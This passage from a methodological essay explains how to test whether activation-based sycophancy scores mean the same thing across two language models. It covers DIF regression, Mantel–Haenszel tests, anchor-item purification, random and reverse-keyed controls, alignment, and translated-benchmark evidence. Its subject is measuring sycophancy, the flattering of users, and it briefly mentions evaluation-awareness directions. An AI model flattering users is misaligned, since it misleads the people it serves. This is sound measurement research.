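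The choice of criterion can decide the result. Fischer and Karl compared answers from employees in Brazil and New Zealand to 12 questions about helping colleagues and speaking up at work. Requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.009, which is within the 0.01 limit but exceeds the 0.002 limit. The chi-square test also rejected equality (p < 0.001). The first version of the model already fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.086, so Fischer and Karl warn against trusting the later steps at all.

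Chen found a more serious weakness, which is that the change in fit does not grow steadily with the number of biased items when they all err in the same direction. This is probably because a bias in one of 12 prompts stands out against the other 11, while the same bias in all 12 looks like a real difference in the trait. The fit may therefore change least when the bias is most widespread. Chen also found that unequal group sizes make the changes in fit smaller, which is a reason to use 800 personas in each model rather than 1,400 in one and 200 in the other.

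### Testing one prompt at a time

Factor analysis tests the whole set of prompts, while tests for differential item functioning (DIF) look at each one. The common regression method predicts the score on one prompt from a matching score M, which stands in for the trait, and from the group G, which is 0 for model A and 1 for model B:

score = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃(M × G) + error

If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, personas with the same matching score have the same expected score in both models. A nonzero β₂ alone indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. Questionnaire researchers use logistic regression because questionnaire answers fall into categories, but ordinary regression works for projections.

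Take the sum of the poem, business plan and essay scores as M. The regression lines for the other two prompts are then

medical question: 0.25 + 0.25M in A, 6.25 + 0.25M in B

political opinion: −0.5 + 0.5M in A, −2 + M in B

For the medical prompt, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is 0, so the gap between the models is the same at every trait level. For the political prompt, β₂ is −1.5 and β₃ is 0.5, so the gap grows with the trait. At a matching score of 11, the political prompt scores 5 in model A and 9 in model B. It had looked like the most comparable prompt in the table because its averages under each instruction were identical in both models.

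Errors in the matching score can create false DIF. When M is noisy, the regression pulls each persona's estimated trait towards its own model's average, so a fair prompt can appear biased if the models' averages differ. Computing the matching score from more prompts reduces this problem.

With thousands of replies, even a tiny bias will be statistically significant, so the researcher also needs an effect size. One option is the gain in explained variance (R²) from adding the group and interaction terms. By one convention, a gain below 0.13 is negligible and one above 0.26 is large, though critics say this misses too many biased items. Another option is dMACS, which can be read in standard deviations. To compute it, the researcher squares the gap between the two models' expected scores at each trait level, averages the squares over one group's cases, takes the square root and divides by the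 pooled standard deviation. In the invented data, if that standard deviation is 3 for both prompts, dMACS is 2.0 for the medical prompt and 0.86 for the political prompt, where the gaps over B's cases are 0, 2 and 4. The conventional thresholds are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one.

These measures can also disagree. In Fischer and Karl's data, one question about helping had a dMACS of 0.40 and failed the chi-square test for DIF, but an R² criterion of 0.01 did not flag it. The researcher should therefore choose the measure and its cutoff before looking at the results.

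For yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a score crosses a monitor's alarm level, the usual method is the Mantel–Haenszel test. It sorts cases into bands with similar matching scores and compares the models within each band. Suppose each band has 100 replies from each model. In the low band, the monitor flags 20 replies from A and 40 from B, and in the high band it flags 60 and 80. The combined odds ratio is

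(40 × 80/200 + 80 × 40/200) / (60 × 20/200 + 20 × 60/200) = 32/12 ≈ 2.7

At the same matching score, the odds of an alarm are 2.7 times as high in B. Testing organisations multiply the logarithm of this ratio by 2.35, which gives 2.3 here, and they usually call anything above 1.5 large. The test can miss non-uniform DIF. For example, if the counts for A and B in the high band were swapped, the two bands would cancel out and the ratio would be exactly 1.

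### Choosing anchor items

The regression used the poem, business plan and essay as anchor items, the indicators assumed to work alike in both models. A researcher with real data doesn't know in advance which prompts can serve as anchors. She could start by matching on the total of all five scores, but *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* notes that a total is a good matching score only if no item has DIF or the biases cancel out.

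The standard remedy is purification. The researcher removes the most biased prompt from the matching score, tests all the prompts again, and repeats until the remaining ones agree. The table shows, for each round, how much higher B scores than A at one matching score.

| Prompt | All five prompts (total of 20) | Without medical (total of 12) | Without medical and political (total of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
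| Poem | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Business plan | −2.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Essay | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Medical question | +4.9 | +5.7 | +6 |
| Political opinion | −0.3 | +1.3 | +4 |

The political prompt is biased, but it has the smallest gap in the first round, so a researcher who chose anchor items from that round would have picked it first. By the third round, the three remaining prompts have exactly the same gap. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* cautions that purification may work less well for short scales, because each item removed makes the matching score less precise. This is another reason to start with 12 prompts.

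Purification and similar methods usually assume that most items are free of DIF. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) make this assumption explicit with the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. They shift one group's item values up or down until a few items account for nearly all the remaining differences. Suppose four prompts differ between two models by 1, 1, 1 and 7 points. Subtracting the average gap of 2.5 leaves differences on all four prompts and a Gini index of 0.25. Subtracting 1 instead leaves differences of 0, 0, 0 and 6 and an index of 0.75, the maximum for four items. In the second solution, only the fourth prompt has DIF, and the 1-point gap on the others counts as a real difference in the trait.

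Strobl and colleagues stress that researchers cannot check from the test data whether they have chosen the right anchor items, because the latent scale has no natural zero point. The invented data fit a second explanation equally well. If the instructions produce just as much sycophancy in B as in A, the political prompt has the same loading in both models and the other four have half the loading in B. Four of the five prompts behave alike, which favours the first explanation, but those four could share a fault.

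The human ratings can show which explanation is right. Suppose raters give A's replies averages of 10, 30 and 50 under the three instructions and B's replies 10, 20 and 30. B's replies under the strong instruction are about as sycophantic as A's under the medium one, and the poem, business plan and essay scores add up to 11 in both cases. This supports the first explanation. If B's averages had also been 10, 30 and 50, the political prompt would have been the better anchor item.

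Scores on the poem, business plan and essay are comparable between the two models, but averages over all five prompts are not. On the three comparable prompts, A averages 3.7 and B averages 2.3, so the original ranking was wrong. These averages measure how strongly the same instructions affect each model. To compare the models' default behaviour, the researcher would score their ordinary replies to the same three prompts.

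### Problems peculiar to activations

Using a new conversation for each prompt keeps the indicators from sharing noise from a single activation, but all 12 replies still follow the same character description. A long description might raise all 12 scores whatever the level of sycophancy, and this increase would appear in the factor analysis as part of the trait. The researcher should therefore vary the length and style of the descriptions independently of the instructed strength. To test several directions, she can fit each one to a separate set of example texts and use it with different prompts.

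The number of models tested limits how far the results generalize. A study that treats personas as cases can compare models A and B, but it can't support a claim about Llama and Qwen models in general. A general claim requires counting each model as one case, and versions of the same model are not independent cases. Didenko and colleagues note that standard methods need about 50 independent groups of observations. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time.

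The hardest problem is that all the anchor items may shift together. The model processes every prompt with the same weights, and the scores often use the same trait direction, so a fault in that direction could affect every item. A mistranslation in a questionnaire, by contrast, usually affects only one question.

A second experiment can test for such a shift. A third model writes replies for all 1,600 personas, and the researcher randomly assigns each reply to A or B to read. Apart from chance, both models then read texts with the same average sycophancy and the same spread. If the factor analysis still shows a higher average in B, something other than the text has raised B's scores on every anchor item. If it shows twice as much spread in B as in A, B's loadings are probably twice as large. The researcher can use these differences to correct the scores if reading a sycophantic reply affects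 the activations in the same way as writing one.

### Random, shuffled and reverse-keyed controls

A direction unrelated to sycophancy might pass many of these tests. A strong instruction changes a reply's length, tone and vocabulary, and these changes move activations in many directions at once. Scores on a random direction could therefore correlate across the 12 prompts and fit a model with one latent trait. The researcher should repeat the whole analysis with a few hundred random directions and count how many do as well as the sycophancy direction.

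Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control, which Noël used to check evaluation-awareness directions. A direction fitted to shuffled labels depends on the same texts and activations as the real one but not on the trait. The researcher should run several such directions through the whole analysis too.

Reverse-keyed items detect a different fault. In a questionnaire, someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both is responding to the format. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to separate trait from bias in 56 models. If F is the average answer to statements worded for the trait, R the average for those worded against it, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

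trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that averages 4 on both sets of items, rated on a 1-to-5 scale, has a trait estimate of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of 1.

Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item test of the Big Five. Bias towards high or low answers accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% among 20,993 people. Five models gave the same answer to every item. The bias was weaker in proprietary models but was still present. Some models favoured high answers and others low ones, so the bias isn't simply a tendency to agree.

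The bias also made poor tests look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, including behavioural tasks, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with how closely a measure's items agreed. Measures with few or no reversed items had reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96, but agreement fell to about zero on balanced measures. A set of test prompts in which the sycophantic reply always agrees with the user could look reliable for the same reason. The set should also include prompts where flattery requires disagreement, such as "My essay is terrible, isn't it?"

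She can also reverse the direction, but she has to fit a new one, because projecting onto the negative of the sycophancy direction only changes the sign of every score. She can fit one direction to sycophantic and neutral replies and another to frank and neutral replies. Suppose a chat reply scores 5 on sycophancy and −3 on frankness. Half the difference is 4 and half the sum is 1. If medical subject matter adds 3 points to both scores, they become 8 and 0. Half the difference is still 4, but half the sum rises by the 3 points added, to 4. This works only if frankness is the opposite of sycophancy in the model's activations. Sun and Zhang's altruism direction barely responded to instructions to be selfish, which suggests that some traits have no such opposite.

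### What to do when a test fails

If a test fails, the researcher may still be able to compare the models using partial invariance, which lets the faulty prompts have different loadings or intercepts in each model and keeps those of the other prompts equal. According to Zercher and colleagues, the usual minimum is two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts, and the invented dataset has three. But two prompts that agree could easily share a bias, and *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that even one biased anchor item can make the results misleading.

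Another option is to allow small differences in every loading and intercept. Zercher and colleagues compared this approximate approach with the exact one on three survey questions about universalism, a value that covers equality, tolerance and care for nature. They had answers from 173,071 people in 15 countries over six rounds, which made 90 groups. They could compare the averages of 37 groups with the exact approach and 73 with the approximate one. The approximate approach makes more comparisons possible because it allows more bias, so the researcher has to decide how much bias would be harmless for her purpose.

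The alignment method replaces the search for anchor items with a calculation. It first fits a separate measurement model in each group, then sets the groups' trait averages and spreads so that most loadings and intercepts nearly match and only a few differ a lot. In the invented data, it would set B's spread to half of A's, which leaves one loading unequal, rather than make the spreads the same, which leaves four unequal.

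Cintron and colleagues report that, in simulations, the resulting averages can be trusted if fewer than 25% of the loadings or intercepts differ. In the depression questionnaire they examined, 24% of the loadings differed, just under this limit. Alignment was designed for many groups, and Fischer and Karl warn that the calculation may not reach a solution with only two. Alignment would therefore suit a study of 20 contexts or models better than a comparison of A with B. Like purification, it would miss a bias common to most of the prompts.

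### Translated benchmarks and the limits of rankings

The best evidence on how often DIF occurs in tests of language models comes from translated questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated about 100 models as test takers and languages as groups. They used school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and exam questions in seven (Global MMLU). Their anchor items were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English after allowing for the language's overall difficulty, and corrected for the large number of tests.

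On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions had significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. Among the questions with DIF, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points. The researchers used the most stable quarter of the questions as anchor items and did not test them. If none of these had DIF, the share among all questions would be about 36% for MGSM and 24% for MMLU. They tested only difficulty, which corresponds roughly to the intercept. The counterpart of the loading varied so much between languages that they could not find anchor items for it.

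Despite this DIF, the models' rankings barely changed. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the questions by their difficulty in one language, then used them to rank models left out of the selection. The median rank correlation with the full test in another language was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the items work the same way.

*F07 — Measurement Invariance*, part of Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating research on models' internals, nonetheless proposes rank correlation as the main test. It concerns circuits, the groups of components that researchers believe carry out a task in a model, and faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It calls a rank correlation above 0.9 between two tasks "strong invariance" and considers comparisons between those tasks valid.

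Suppose five circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on one task. If every score is 0.08 higher on another task, with no change in quality, the rank correlation is still 1. A score of 0.85 would then represent better quality on the first task than on the second, which is the error the proposal is meant to prevent. Rank correlation can also be low for a sound measure that works identically on both tasks, because if all the circuits are almost equally good, random error will shuffle their order.

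The proposal also recommends a DIF analysis and treats flags on more than 20% of items as a serious problem. The analysis could catch a few faulty prompts, but a constant added to the scores on every prompt would look like a real difference in quality. The researcher would need outside evidence to tell the two apart, as she did for the anchor items.

A companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, compares a measure's average across prompt templates and counts p > 0.05 as a pass. But a small sample can give p > 0.05 even when the averages differ. An equivalence test avoids this problem by setting a tolerance first. If a gap of half a point would be harmless, two templates count as equivalent only when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An interval from −1.2 to 1.8 would pass the p-value test but fail the equivalence test, because the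 true gap could be well over a point. The reverse would happen with an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, because the gap is real but too small to matter.
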